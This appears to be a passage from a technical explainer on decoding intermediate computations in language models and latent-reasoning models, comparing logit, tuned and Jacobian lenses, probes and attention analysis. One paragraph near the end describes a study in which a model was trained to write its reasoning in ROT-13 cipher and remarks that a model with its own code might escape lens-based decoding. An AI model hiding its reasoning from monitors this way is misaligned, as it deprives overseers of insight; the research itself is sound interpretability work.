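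Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens. Each sequence takes one backward pass (a calculation of derivatives) per entry of the vector, or 768 passes for GPT-2 Small. Ten sequences were enough to beat the other two lenses, which would mean 7,680 passes for GPT-2 Small. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that applying the correction to a vector afterward takes a single matrix product.

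The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens both replace the later layers with a linear map, but only the tuned lens tends to decode a middle layer into the model's eventual output. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose one feature of the middle layer marks the presence of an 8 and is either 0 or 1, and the later layers produce a 16 whenever it exceeds 0.5. The tuned lens is fitted to the output, and a straight line through the two cases has a slope of 1, so it translates the feature into "16". The Jacobian lens uses the derivative, which is zero in both cases because a small change to the feature doesn't affect the 16, so it leaves the 16 out. If the feature also makes the model slightly more likely to output "8", the Jacobian lens shows the 8. Real layers have softer thresholds, so the Jacobian lens would still pick up some of the 16.

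*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) studies this gap mathematically. If the middle-layer vectors followed a Gaussian distribution, the average derivative would equal the slope of the best linear fit, a result known as Stein's lemma. Real vectors are not Gaussian, so the two differ, and the paper treats the difference as an error of the Jacobian lens. It is an error for predicting the final vector, but the on-off example suggests that it can help in finding intermediate values. A second error comes from replacing nonlinear functions with linear ones. Both errors grow with the distance to the final layer, which would help explain why the lens fails in early layers.

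A Jacobian lens fitted on ordinary text is also mismatched to latent reasoning, because it covers effects that travel through attention and up through the layers, but not the effects of a vector fed back as the next input. Coconut feeds this vector back without choosing a word, so one could differentiate through the feedback and fit a separate lens for latent positions.

### The linear probe

A linear probe dispenses with W. To recover an intermediate value y from h(ℓ), a researcher collects problems with known values of y and trains a small classifier,

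P(y = k) = softmax(V h(ℓ) + c)ₖ,

whose weights V and c have one row and one entry for each possible value k. In the toy model, a probe trained to detect an 8 would learn to look at the second entry. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the method's popularity to studies of grammar between 2016 and 2019, which tested whether properties such as syntactic category or sentence length could be recovered from a layer.

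Each probe takes little compute to train, but producing the labels takes work, and a full map needs many probes. Decoding two intermediate values at 12 layers and 7 positions would take 168 probes. Each probe also has to be tested on problems it was not trained on, preferably with new combinations of numbers, because it may have just memorized its training examples.

Its typical failure is to do part of the calculation itself. Suppose a layer holds the 3 and the 5 separately, as amounts x and y along two directions, and the model has not yet added them. A probe can give each candidate sum k the score

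k(x + y) − k²/2,

which is linear in x and y and highest when k = x + y. For 3 and 5, the candidates 7, 8 and 9 score 31.5, 32 and 31.5, so the probe answers 8. Additions are thus especially easy to find too early. Products are less exposed, because 8 × 2 is not a linear function of its factors when both vary. Control tasks, which test how well a probe learns arbitrary labels, catch some failures of this kind.

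### Comparing the lenses on unspoken intermediates

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which a model has to work out a known single-token concept that is neither in the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets cover two-step factual questions, arithmetic that depends on the order of operations, prompts in several languages, passages that evoke an unnamed concept, rhyming couplets, and misspelled words. For each prompt, the team chose one position in advance and counted the concept as recovered if it was among the lens's top k tokens there at any layer. They combined the results for many values of k into one score, which is 1 for a lens that always ranks the concept first.

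The Jacobian lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on factual questions and unnamed concepts, and large on the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on unnamed concepts and couplets. In those two sets the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break, so a lens that favours the next token shows little else.

The order reversed when the lenses were tested on predicting the model's next token. The tuned lens was best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens was worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Both results can hold, as shown by a factual question that a model answers with "red" after identifying Mars. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive depths. The logit lens gave "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers and word fragments below them. The tuned lens ranked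 "red" first from 38% of the way up, and "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks.

The scoring rule puts the tuned lens at some disadvantage, because a hit at any layer counts and a lens that repeats one word at every layer gets fewer distinct guesses than one whose readings vary. But interventions also favor the Jacobian lens. Gurnee and colleagues removed the component of the model's vectors along each lens's direction for the intermediate concept. On the factual questions, this changed the output about twice as much for the Jacobian lens as for the other two. Exchanging one concept for another along Jacobian-lens directions also produced the answer implied by the new concept substantially more often, in models of three sizes. The Jacobian lens evidently finds directions closer to the ones the model uses, at least in ordinary text.

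The team also measured how far the lenses agree at each depth of Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the layers rescaled to run from 0 to 100:

| Depth | What the lenses show |
|---|---|
| 0–33 | No two lenses agree, and none gives meaningful readings |
| About 38–58 | The Jacobian lens begins to recover intermediates; the logit lens mostly does not |
| About 62–92 | The logit lens also recovers intermediates and moves towards the Jacobian lens; the tuned lens keeps showing the output |
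| Final few layers | All three show the next token |

In the lowest third of the layers, the tuned lens still predicts the next token better than the logit lens, but almost entirely because of the constant b(ℓ), which is the same for every input. Its predictions there reflect which tokens the model tends to produce in general, not the problem at hand.

In the earlier invented example, the model computes the 8 in layer 4, at the word "members". Layer 4 is a third of the way up a 12-layer model, so if the proportion carries over, none of the lenses would have found the 8. A variant called the R-lens changes the derivative calculation to limit the build-up of errors. Its developers report clearer early readings on larger models, but not on the smallest ones they tried. *U-Space* (2026), which studies how models represent uncertainty, found no improvement in early layers on its own task. An empty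 lower third may therefore mean that the model has computed nothing yet, or only that no lens can read what it has computed.

The choice of lens also shifts the apparent timing in later layers. The explainer *J-Space* (2026) applied two lenses to a 34-layer Gemma model given the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the Jacobian lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to 24. With the logit lens, "spider" appeared only after layer 26. The model and the prompt were the same, so the decoder alone accounts for the gap of at least five layers. A value can therefore first appear on a map five or more layers after the model computes it.

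The Jacobian lens's advantage over the logit lens varies by model, and part of it comes from counting only the top 100 tokens. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026) tested models on two-step facts, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands, with scripted speakers who unanimously gave a wrong answer. In models that adopted this answer, it looked for the unstated intermediate concept, which in this example is the country. The Jacobian lens placed that concept in the top 100 more often than an unrelated control, by 85 percentage points in Qwen3.5-4B, 22 in Qwen3.6-27B and 24 in Gemma-4-E4B. The logit lens's margins were 6, 0 and 5 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, the Jacobian lens's margin was only 3 points. Without the cut-off at 100, the logit lens also ranked the right concept above the control, by about as much as the Jacobian lens in Qwen3.6-27B and by slightly more in Gemma-4-E4B.

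There is little evidence on which decoder works best for GPT-2. In an informal test on the small and medium versions, the Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at nearly every layer, including all 11 intermediate layers of GPT-2 Small. That test mostly measured how well each lens recovered the model's own next token, and the Jacobian lens also came last on this measure in Anthropic's tests. It did worse on tokens further ahead too, which is harder to dismiss, but the test didn't look for intermediate values that the model never outputs. Anyone who wants to use a Jacobian lens on a GPT-2 Coconut model would first have to check it on problems where the intermediate values are known.

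### How often a search finds a number by chance

If each of m cells on a map has a probability p of containing an 8 by accident, and the cells are independent, the chance of at least one false hit is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. If the top ten in each cell were drawn at random from all of them, p, the chance that a cell contains a false 8, would be 10/50,257, or about 0.02%. A map with 12 layers and 7 positions would then contain a false 8 only 1.7% of the time. But a model working on arithmetic doesn't produce random tokens. If each top-ten list instead contained three different whole numbers drawn at random from 1 to 100, p would be 3%. The chance of at least one false 8 would be 19% across the seven final-layer cells and 92% across all 84 cells.

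The second figure is too high, because each layer changes only part of the vector, so neighbouring cells often show the same tokens. If the token lists stayed the same over blocks of four layers, the 84 cells would amount to 21 independent ones. The chance of a hit somewhere on the map would then be 47%, which is still far too high for such a hit to count as evidence.

How often a given false number actually appears also depends on the lens. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that in early layers, common tokens dominate the tuned lens's readings, while tokens outside the thousand most common dominate the logit lens's readings.

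The remedy is to run the same search for a control value that is equally likely to appear by chance but plays no part in the problem. Ni and Zou took each control from another fact of the same category, such as a country for a country, and subtracted its hit rate from that of the real concept. In the first model they tested, the control was among the top 100 tokens 2% to 5% of the time. A token drawn at random would be there only 0.04% to 0.08% of the time, depending on the model's vocabulary, so using random tokens as the baseline would set it at least 25 times too low. They also chose the layers on a separate set of facts and fixed that choice before testing, so they could not pick whichever layer happened to look best.

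For arithmetic, the control could be an intermediate value from another problem with the same wording and numbers of similar size. The team problem doesn't suit this control because every number from 1 to 9 is either in the question or a short calculation away (4 is 2 × (5 − 3), 6 is 3 × 2, 7 is 5 + 2 and 9 is 3 × (5 − 2)). A "control" 7 on the map might therefore be a real by-product of the model's work. A problem with larger numbers, such as 17 and 26, leaves more values that no calculation in the problem would produce.

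With many problems, a researcher can keep each problem's map intact, shuffle the lists of intermediate values among the maps, and repeat the whole search a thousand times to see how often the shuffled lists do as well as the true ones. Each shuffled search must cover the same layers, positions and top-k lists as the real one. Because the maps stay whole, the test accounts for the similarity between neighbouring cells and for numbers that a lens tends to rank highly. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a logit-lens study, uses similar permutation tests and also divides its significance threshold by the number of tests (0.05/12 = 0.0042). For separate claims about 84 cells, the threshold would be 0.05/84, or about 0.0006, which is stricter than necessary when the cells overlap.

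### Small trials on CODI

Few people have tried anything but the logit lens on latent thoughts. The team problem and a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B come from Cywinski, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can we interpret latent reasoning using current mechanistic interpretability tools?*. They applied the plain logit lens at every layer and found the 8 and the 16 at two of the latent positions, but not the final answer. In two informal posts in 2026, an individual researcher applied tuned lenses and a probe to the same model.

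The first post compares a lens trained on ordinary text tokens with lenses trained on the latent vectors. On the team problem, the lens trained on text showed a 10 at the first, third and fifth latent thoughts, where the logit lens had shown only 8 and 16. The correct answer is 24, but the author took the 10 for the final answer. Without a control value, we can't tell whether the 10 is what the model was about to print, 5 × 2, 3 + 5 + 2, or an accident. Even a 24 would have been ambiguous, since a tuned lens may predict a likely output that the vector doesn't yet contain.

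Training on latent vectors worked less well, contrary to what the author expected. Those lenses tended to repeat the final layer, which the author attributed to overfitting. A lens trained on the even-numbered thoughts produced more words and line breaks, while one trained on the odd-numbered thoughts produced only numbers, even at a position before the latent reasoning began. The training data came from just 500 problems. The trials reveal little about CODI's reasoning, but they show that a tuned lens's training set can strongly affect what it decodes at each layer.

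The second post describes a probe that separates final answers from intermediate results. It responded most strongly at the third and fifth thoughts, whereas the tuned lenses had the final answer among their top tokens most often at the second and fourth. The author warns that intermediate results outnumbered final answers by about four to one in the probe's data. A classifier that always chose "intermediate" would therefore be right about 80% of the time.

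### Matching the decoder to the question

The logit lens is the sensible choice for a first map of a GPT-2 Coconut or CODI model. It takes almost no compute and needs no training data that could distort its results. Gurnee and colleagues found it very useful in practice despite its weakness in lower layers. Because of that weakness, an 8 missing from the lower half of the map is very little evidence that the model hasn't computed it there.

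The Jacobian lens is better suited to the middle layers, where a value may exist well before the logit lens shows it, and to finding directions for a later intervention. Most of the evidence for it comes from models much larger than GPT-2 processing ordinary text, so it needs separate validation on a latent model. The tuned lens measures only how early the final-layer reading becomes predictable. If it predicts 122 from layer 5 on the crab problem, the information that determines the 122 is probably present by then, whether or not the model has done the calculation.

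All three lenses decode single tokens, so long numbers are ambiguous at every layer. A decoded 35 might belong to 35, 350 or 35649. The lenses also can't decode a quantity that has no word of its own, such as "the total before Rani's crabs", unless its value is a single token. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions of the Jacobian lens to longer words and phrases, but the standard version is limited to single tokens.

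Researchers can train a probe on any quantity they can label, including long numbers, and on the early layers where the lenses fail. That makes a probe the best option for testing whether an 8 is already decodable at layer 3. But they have to decide in advance what to look for. In the crab problem, labels taken from the reference solution would include the 76. If the model adds all three numbers at once, a probe trained on that 76 could still succeed by adding the 36 and the 40 itself.

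## Extracting attention weights from every layer and head

A decoder can show that a vector contains an 8, but not where the 8 came from. In the team problem, the model may have added the 3 and the 5 at the latent position where the 8 is readable, or it may have copied the 8 from an earlier position. Layers can bring in information from other positions only through attention, so the attention weights help distinguish these cases. If heads at that position put most of their weight on "3" and "5", and the 8 appears a layer later, the model probably did the addition there. If they put most of their weight on an earlier latent position that already decodes to 8, the model probably copied the number.

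### The full record

In layer ℓ, head h at position i gives position j the weight

A(ℓ, h)ᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d),

where the sum runs over all positions m up to i. The queries q and keys k belong to that head, and d is their length, which is 64 in GPT-2 Small. With L layers, H heads per layer and T positions, the full record has L × H × T × T entries.

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 heads in total. Suppose a CODI run consists of a 52-token question, the opening marker, six latent positions, the closing marker and the four tokens of "The answer is:". The run then has 64 positions, and its attention matrices have 144 × 64 × 64 = 589,824 entries. Nearly half of these are zero because positions cannot attend to later ones. The seven rows from the opening marker to the last latent position contain 56,448 unmasked weights.

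Many fast implementations of attention never store the attention weights, so a researcher usually has to switch to a slower one that returns them. The model also processes latent positions one at a time, so each step returns one new row of weights per head, and the researcher has to collect these rows.

A row shows which positions a given position attended to while its vector was being computed, and the layer numbers give the order. If an 8 can be decoded at that position after layer 6, only attention in layers 1 to 6 can have contributed to it there, so a layer 9 head that attends to the 3 and the 5 cannot explain it.

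Attention weights also miss information that the model can use without attending to another position, such as a fed-back vector, which is already in the residual stream when the first layer starts. In Carmen's crossword problem, where 30 appears at thought 1, heavy weights on the question's 3 and 10 would suggest that attention fetched the operands, but if the weights were light, we couldn't tell whether thought 0 had supplied the operands or an already computed 30. Token labels can also mislead, because by layer 8 the position labelled with a full stop may hold a number from earlier in the sentence, and a head that attends to the full stop may be fetching that number.

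### CODI's attended tokens

Shen and colleagues listed the ten most attended tokens next to the decoded tokens of each latent thought, omitting the first token of the sequence because every thought attends to it. In their example, the second thought attends to a 1 and a 7 and decodes to 7, and they infer that the layers multiplied the two numbers. But copying the 7 would give the same output, because 1 × 7 is 7. A later result in the same problem, 20 + 7 = 27, is a better test because copying either operand would not produce 27.

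The paper does not explain how 144 heads became one list. The ranking could have come from one head, one layer or all of them. A researcher who later reproduced the lists on GPT-2 asked one of the authors, who replied that the team had averaged the weights over every layer and head, with no other tricks:

Āᵢⱼ = (1 / LH) Σ A(ℓ, h)ᵢⱼ, summed over all ℓ and h.

In the reproduction, the top decoded token was an intermediate result at odd-numbered latent positions and a seemingly random character at even-numbered ones. In most examples, each odd position attended to the two operands of an operation. When an operand was in the question, the attention sometimes fell on an unrelated token just after it, as we would expect if that token already contained information about the number. Even positions attended most strongly to the position before them. When a later step depended on an earlier result,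 it attended to the even position after the result rather than the odd position where the result could be decoded.

Towards the end, the decoded number stopped changing while still one operation short of the answer, as in Walt's problem. These observations come from a set of examples, with no count of how often the pattern fails. The same attention averages also looked meaningful when the model wrote its steps out as text, so readable attention is not unique to latent thoughts.

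### Positions that compute and positions that store

Peters, Goyal and colleagues had already described this alternation in *Scratchpad Thinking* (2025), which studied a CODI model based on GPT-2 Small. Besides averaging attention, they used probes built on sparse autoencoders (networks trained to split a vector into many features, only a few of them active at once), patched activations, and forced the model to answer early. They concluded that even-numbered steps store numbers and odd-numbered steps operate on them. Disturbing the numerical features did the most damage at the storage steps, while accuracy jumped when the model was forced to answer after the computation steps. If these results hold, the alternation affects what the model does and is not just a pattern in the readouts.

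Which vectors are "odd" and "even" depends on where the count begins. Cywinski and colleagues count the vector produced at the opening marker as the first of seven, though their summary gives the total as six. They find the team problem's 8 and 16 in the third and fifth vectors. Shen and colleagues start numbering after the marker. The table lines up the two counts and includes the top tokens from Walt's walking problem for comparison.

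| Position that produces the vector | Counting from 0 | Counting from 1 | Walt's problem | Team problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 0 | 1 | 24 | |
| First latent position | 1 | 2 | punctuation | |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 28 | 8 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | punctuation | |
| Fourth | 4 | 5 | 28 | 16 |
| Fifth | 5 | 6 | punctuation | |
| Sixth | 6 | 7 | 28 | |

The readable positions are even when counted from 0 and odd when counted from 1. *Latent Reasoning Sprint 1* appears to mix the two numberings. It seems to number its own vectors from 0, but it compares its latents 3 and 5 with the third and fifth vectors of Cywinski and colleagues, which would be its latents 2 and 4. Some of the agreement it reports may therefore be between different positions.

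It is less clear which positions *Scratchpad Thinking* calls storage. If it counts from 1, they would be the unreadable ones, as in the GPT-2 reproduction. If it counts from 0, they would be the readable ones. That would fit a result from Cywinski and colleagues, who found that accuracy fell when they overwrote the third or fifth vector with an average from problems with different intermediate values, but not when they overwrote the others in the same way.

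The two readings may describe the same vector, because an 8 in the final layer of a readable position becomes the input to the next position. Heads at later positions can read that vector only after the model has fed it back. This would explain why later operations in the reproduction attended to the position after the result, and why that position looked like storage even though its own output was unreadable.

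The alternation may not be a general feature of latent reasoning. Aswal and colleagues also found it in GPT-2 versions of Coconut, but its strength differed and the readable positions did not always fall in the same places. In their Llama version of CODI, the strict alternation disappeared. Cywinski and colleagues saw values at alternate positions in a Llama model, but on templates that always have exactly two intermediate results.

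### What averaging hides

If one of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads puts a weight of 0.9 on an operand and the others put none there, the average across heads is 0.9 / 144, or about 0.006. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 512 heads, it would be under 0.002. Real heads spread some weight everywhere. If the other 143 heads in GPT-2 Small each give the operand 0.01, its average rises to about 0.016. A comma that gets 0.02 from every head would still rank above it, even though no head attends strongly to the comma.

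The average also discards which layer each weight came from. A weight of 0.9 contributes the same 0.006 whether the head is in layer 2, with many layers left to add the 3 and the 5, or in layer 11, with almost none. The average also can't show whether both operands were available together before the 8 appeared, because fetching both early gives the same two averages as fetching the 3 early and the 5 late. It doesn't show how many heads were involved either, since four heads at 0.9 and 144 heads at 0.025 both average 0.025.

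The average is still a reasonable first screen because it reduces the example's 589,824 entries to 4,096, which a person can look at as a single picture. If an operand stands out, either many heads attend to it or several attend to it very strongly. At an average of 0.05, for instance, its weights across all heads add up to 7.2, about what seven heads would contribute if they attended to nothing else. The average is most informative when a researcher compares it across prompts that differ in one respect, because the attention common to all the prompts then largely cancels out. If an operand doesn't stand out, that is only weak evidence that no head attends to it, because the average would hide a single strong head.

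Averaging within each layer keeps the layer-by-layer timing and raises the lone head's contribution to 0.9 / 12 = 0.075. Taking the largest weight in each layer preserves the whole 0.9, but accidental hits then accumulate, as they do in a search through decoded numbers. If each head independently had a 2% chance of putting more than half its weight on a given number for no relevant reason, at least one of the 144 would do so about 95% of the time. A researcher should therefore choose the head on one set of problems and check it on another where the operand sits elsewhere in the sentence, which would rule out a head that always attends to the ninth token.

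### Why a large weight may matter little

A head's output depends on its value vectors as well as its weights. Suppose a head gives a comma a weight of 0.8 and the 5 a weight of 0.2. If the comma's value vector has length 0.1 and the 5's has length 4, their contributions have lengths 0.08 and 0.8, so the 5 contributes ten times as much despite having a quarter of the weight.

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing relevant to retrieve may put its weight on tokens with such small vectors, which add little to its output. In many models most of the weight goes to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. This is presumably why Shen and colleagues found that every thought attends to that token. Deleting it from the list removes the most obvious sink, but punctuation and special markers can attract weight in the same way.

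Latent positions can also attract attention by default. Aswal and colleagues took the attention weights from the marker that ends the latent stretch, averaged them over all layers and heads, and summed the weights on latent positions. The total was significant even in an ordinary GPT-2 that was given latent positions but never trained to use them. This may be partly because the latent positions are close to the marker.

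How much a model attends to its latent positions can be a poor guide to how much its accuracy depends on them. On the logic task, the GPT-2 control with blank tokens attended to its latent positions, yet removing them left its accuracy at about 95%. On arithmetic, the Llama CODI model gave its thoughts only a small share of its attention, but removing them cut its accuracy from 44.6% to 23.5%. Some of that drop may come from the unfamiliar format, and tokens after the marker could also have attended to the thoughts, but a small average share evidently does not mean the model can do without them.

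Weights can also change without affecting the output. If two positions hold the same 8 and have identical value vectors, a head produces the same result whether it splits its weight between them 0.9 to 0.1 or 0.1 to 0.9. The weights would point to a different source in each case, and neither source would be necessary.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were disputing such cases before the current language models. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on tasks such as text classification and question answering. The attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of which words mattered, including how much the output changed when a word was left out. For many inputs, they could also find a very different set of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued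 that if two incompatible sets of weights give the same answer, neither can be presented as the reason for it.

Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so swapping in new weights for one input at a time does not produce a model that anyone could have trained. When they trained whole models to keep the same predictions with different attention, convincing alternatives were harder to find. The original weights also helped a simpler model more than the altered ones did when it used them as a fixed guide. They added that an explanation can be plausible without being the only one possible. But they conceded that on some of the datasets a model with uniform weights did about as well, which left attention little to explain.

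Much of the disagreement was over what counts as an explanation. A layer-by-position map needs the weights only to show where a head read from, which is less than either side meant by an explanation. Jain and Wallace's objections mostly concern the further step of inferring how much that read mattered to the answer. This inference is harder in a transformer than in their networks, because many more heads and layers come between the read and the output.

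### Measuring what attention carries

The simplest improvement is to scale each weight by the size of what it brings in. If W_O is the matrix that maps a head's output into the residual stream, position j contributes

cᵢⱼ = Aᵢⱼ W_O vⱼ

to position i, and the length of cᵢⱼ replaces the bare weight. Kobayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, applied this idea to the language model BERT. They found that heavy attention to its separator tokens often came with small vectors, so those tokens contributed much less than their weights implied. The calculation needs only the stored value vectors and one extra matrix product.

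The length of cᵢⱼ still does not identify its content. A long vector may carry grammatical information and no number, or another head may cancel it. A researcher can also use a probe or a lens to find a direction that represents 8 and measure how much of cᵢⱼ lies along it, but the reliability of this measurement depends on how accurately the direction represents 8.

Blocking a link tests whether the model needs it. The researcher sets the score between positions i and j to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight zero, and checks whether the answer changes. Liang and Pan used blocking on CODI. Blocking also increases the head's other weights at position i by a factor of 1 / (1 − Aᵢⱼ), because the weights must still sum to one. Blocking a weight of 0.9 multiplies the others by ten, and the answer may change for that reason alone. Blocking an equally strong link to an irrelevant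 token gives a fair comparison. A null result can also mislead, because the model may be able to get the 5 from a neighbouring token that has already picked it up. It therefore often makes sense to block several tokens and layers at once.

An experiment in *SCIT* (Ding, Huang and Yang, 2026) separates the choice of source from the content more directly than either method. It uses the key-value cache, in which keys help set the attention weights and values are what the heads carry. In one problem, Alice has 7 red and 8 blue balls and gives away 2 red ones, which leaves 5 red balls and 13 in total. A second problem supplies 11 red balls after the transfer. If the 11 replaces Alice's 5 and the model still adds her 8 blue balls, it should answer 19.

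In GPT-2 models, copying the cached values of the latent positions from the second problem to the first made the predicted answer the highest-scoring candidate in at least 99.6% of cases. Copying values from only the ninth and tenth of the twelve layers still achieved 87.5% to 99.2%. Copying the keys alone had a much weaker effect. Normal use never combines one problem's keys with another's values, and Ding and colleagues caution that the weak result does not make keys irrelevant. The result also varies with model and task. In several models with 8 billion parameters, the information came from the prompt's part of the cache, not from the latent positions.

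At the next position, the lowest layer with swapped values computes exactly the same attention weights as before, because its queries and keys have not changed. Its attention maps therefore don't show the swap, even though the values its heads read now lead the model towards 19 instead of 13.

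## What decoding every layer shows in ordinary language models

When an ordinary language model has to answer immediately, without writing out its steps, it can only carry them out in successive layers of a single forward pass. If decoding every layer can show the order in which a model computes intermediate values, that order should be easiest to see in this case.

### Two-hop questions

A model can complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is" with "Yoko Ono" by first finding the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse. Each lookup is called a hop, and Lennon, who isn't named in the prompt, is called the bridge. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) built 82,020 such questions from Wikidata and looked for the bridge and the answer inside six LLaMA and Pythia models. They discarded any question that a model could answer from a shortened prompt (here, "The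 spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is"), because the model could then reach the answer without the bridge.

Their decoder, Patchscopes, uses the model itself to put a vector into words. They inserted the vector from one word of the question at a placeholder in a second prompt made up of names followed by short descriptions. If the model then wrote about John Lennon, they counted the vector as encoding him. The table gives the mean layer at which each name first became decodable, for questions the model answered correctly.

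| Model (number of layers) | Lennon, at "Imagine" | Ono, at the last word | Lennon, at the last word |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 16.2 | 15.3 |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 16.9 | 18.2 |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 13.5 | 14.3 |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 30.7 | 35.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 14.1 | 11.4 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 13.5 | 12.2 |

In every model, the bridge appears at "Imagine" several layers before the answer appears at the last word. Biran and colleagues also found signs of information moving between the two positions, mostly in the middle layers, in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions. They tested for this partly by blocking attention from the last word to "Imagine" over seven layers at a time.

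In three of the four LLaMA models, however, Lennon becomes decodable at the last word only after Ono does (last column), so decoding that position alone would put the two hops in the wrong order. The averages also cover different questions, because each includes only those where decoding succeeded, which for LLaMA 2 13B was 49% for Lennon at "Imagine" and 71% for Ono.

Biran and colleagues then examined questions that a model got wrong even though it could answer each hop separately. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later on these questions than on the ones the model got right. The largest gap was in LLaMA 3 8B, where the mean layer was 8.9 for correct answers and 11.9 for wrong ones. Their explanation is that a model stores facts in the weights of particular layers, so if Lennon appears too late, the computation may already have passed the layers that could supply his spouse.

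To test this, they copied a vector from a higher layer into a lower layer at the same position and let the model continue from there, which they call back-patching. Much like Coconut's feedback, this sends the vector through some layers a second time. Back-patching corrected 32% to 66% of the wrong answers, depending on the model and the position. This measure is lenient, because a question counted as corrected if any pair of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has hundreds of pairs. The results show that the model could often have retrieved the missing fact, but they don't show how to do so in practice, since nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

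### 21, then 42, then 49

Even after filtering, a model might link a song to a person through an association that skips the bridge. Such shortcuts are less likely in arithmetic with arbitrary numbers. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which it correctly completed with 49. They decoded its layers with the Jacobian lens, which translates a vector according to its average effect on current and later outputs.

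At the last position of the prompt, 21, 42 and 49 are all absent through roughly the first third of the layers, then rise in the rankings together. They separate around layer 71 on the team's 0-to-100 scale, where 21 reaches first place. Then 42 reaches it about eight layers later and 49 only in the final layers, the same order in which a person would work out the sum.

In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues checked the order with activation patching. For the first intermediate value, 21, they averaged the model's vectors over many prompts in which that value was another number, such as 30, and subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21. They added the difference to the model's vectors at one layer and looked for a shift in the answer towards 30 × 2 + 7 = 67. They repeated this at each layer, with many replacement numbers, and then did the same for 42 and 49.

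Changing the 21 flipped the answer around layer 71 and had no effect much earlier or later. Changing the 42 flipped it around layer 79, and changing the 49 did so only in the last few layers. The patching vectors come from averages over prompts, without using the lens, so the agreement between the two methods is good evidence that the order shown by the lens is right. However, the test covered only one prompt template in one model. The measurements are also fairly coarse, because the team sampled 25 layers, and layers 71 and 79 are only two sampled steps apart.

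Two-hop questions provide broader evidence for this order. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, swapping the bridge for another concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. If the bridge's representation had worked only by containing some of the answer, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The sequence of results leaves out some operations. When Gurnee and colleagues traced the influences between decoded concepts in Sonnet 4.5 on the same sum, the 21 appeared already computed. It received some input from a "seventeen" but none from a 4, and altering the lens's representations of the 4 and the 17 barely affected the answer. They concluded that the first addition happens in a part of the model's vectors that the lens doesn't capture.

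In the multiplication step, the number 2 never appeared as a decoded concept, but the word "doubled" did. Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" changed the answer to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. The model had apparently combined the operator and the operand into one operation. A researcher who searched the map only for 4, 17, 2 and 7 would have missed this operation.

### Early, middle and late layers

Gurnee and colleagues divide the network into three bands, with boundaries at about layers 38 and 92. They first compared the geometry of the lens's word directions between every pair of layers. The geometry was highly similar within each of three blocks of layers: an early one covering about a third of the network, a long middle one and a short late one. Four other measurements change at roughly the same depths.

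| Measurement | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the lens's top tokens include the model's next token | Almost never | Slowly increasing | Jumps upwards |
| How sharply the scores favour a few tokens | Hardly at all | Strongly | Less strongly |
| How often nearby positions share a top token | Near chance | Well above chance | Falls back towards chance |
| How many dimensions the lens's word directions occupy | Few | Most | Slightly more |

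The third row is the most useful for finding intermediate values. A concept that stays at the top of the list over several positions is unlikely to be just the next word, which usually changes from one position to the next. In the middle band, the model seems to keep representing such concepts, while in the late band it shifts to representing the token it is about to produce.

All of these measurements depend on the lens, which may simply fail in the early layers, so Gurnee and colleagues also ran an experiment that avoids it. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a blend of two countries' input vectors,

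(1 − α)e_B + αe_A,

and raised α from 0 to 1. In the early layers, the model's vector at that position moved gradually from country B to country A as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

With the most evenly balanced blends, the vectors in the middle layers still clustered near one country or the other, depending on the sentence. So the model settles on an interpretation of its input at about this depth. But choosing between two countries is a different task from adding two numbers, and the experiment doesn't show whether the early layers already contain intermediate values. The boundaries may also be less sharp than they look. The change is more gradual in some models, and sampling only some of the layers makes it seem more abrupt than it is.

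Decoding only the final layer, which is in the late band, can miss intermediate computation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test in which Sonnet 4.5 was told to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, at later layers, "seven", although the model wrote only the sentence. Partway through the word "crookedly", the final layers showed the rest of that word and no arithmetic.

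Fang and Marks (2025) found a similar split with the logit lens in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in ROT-13, a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. The lens recovered the English words best around layer 58, but the model's output remained in cipher, so decoding only the final layer would have been misleading. The model may have kept the English in its intermediate layers because the training changed it only slightly, and a model that developed its own code might not.

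### Longer problems do not clearly use more layers

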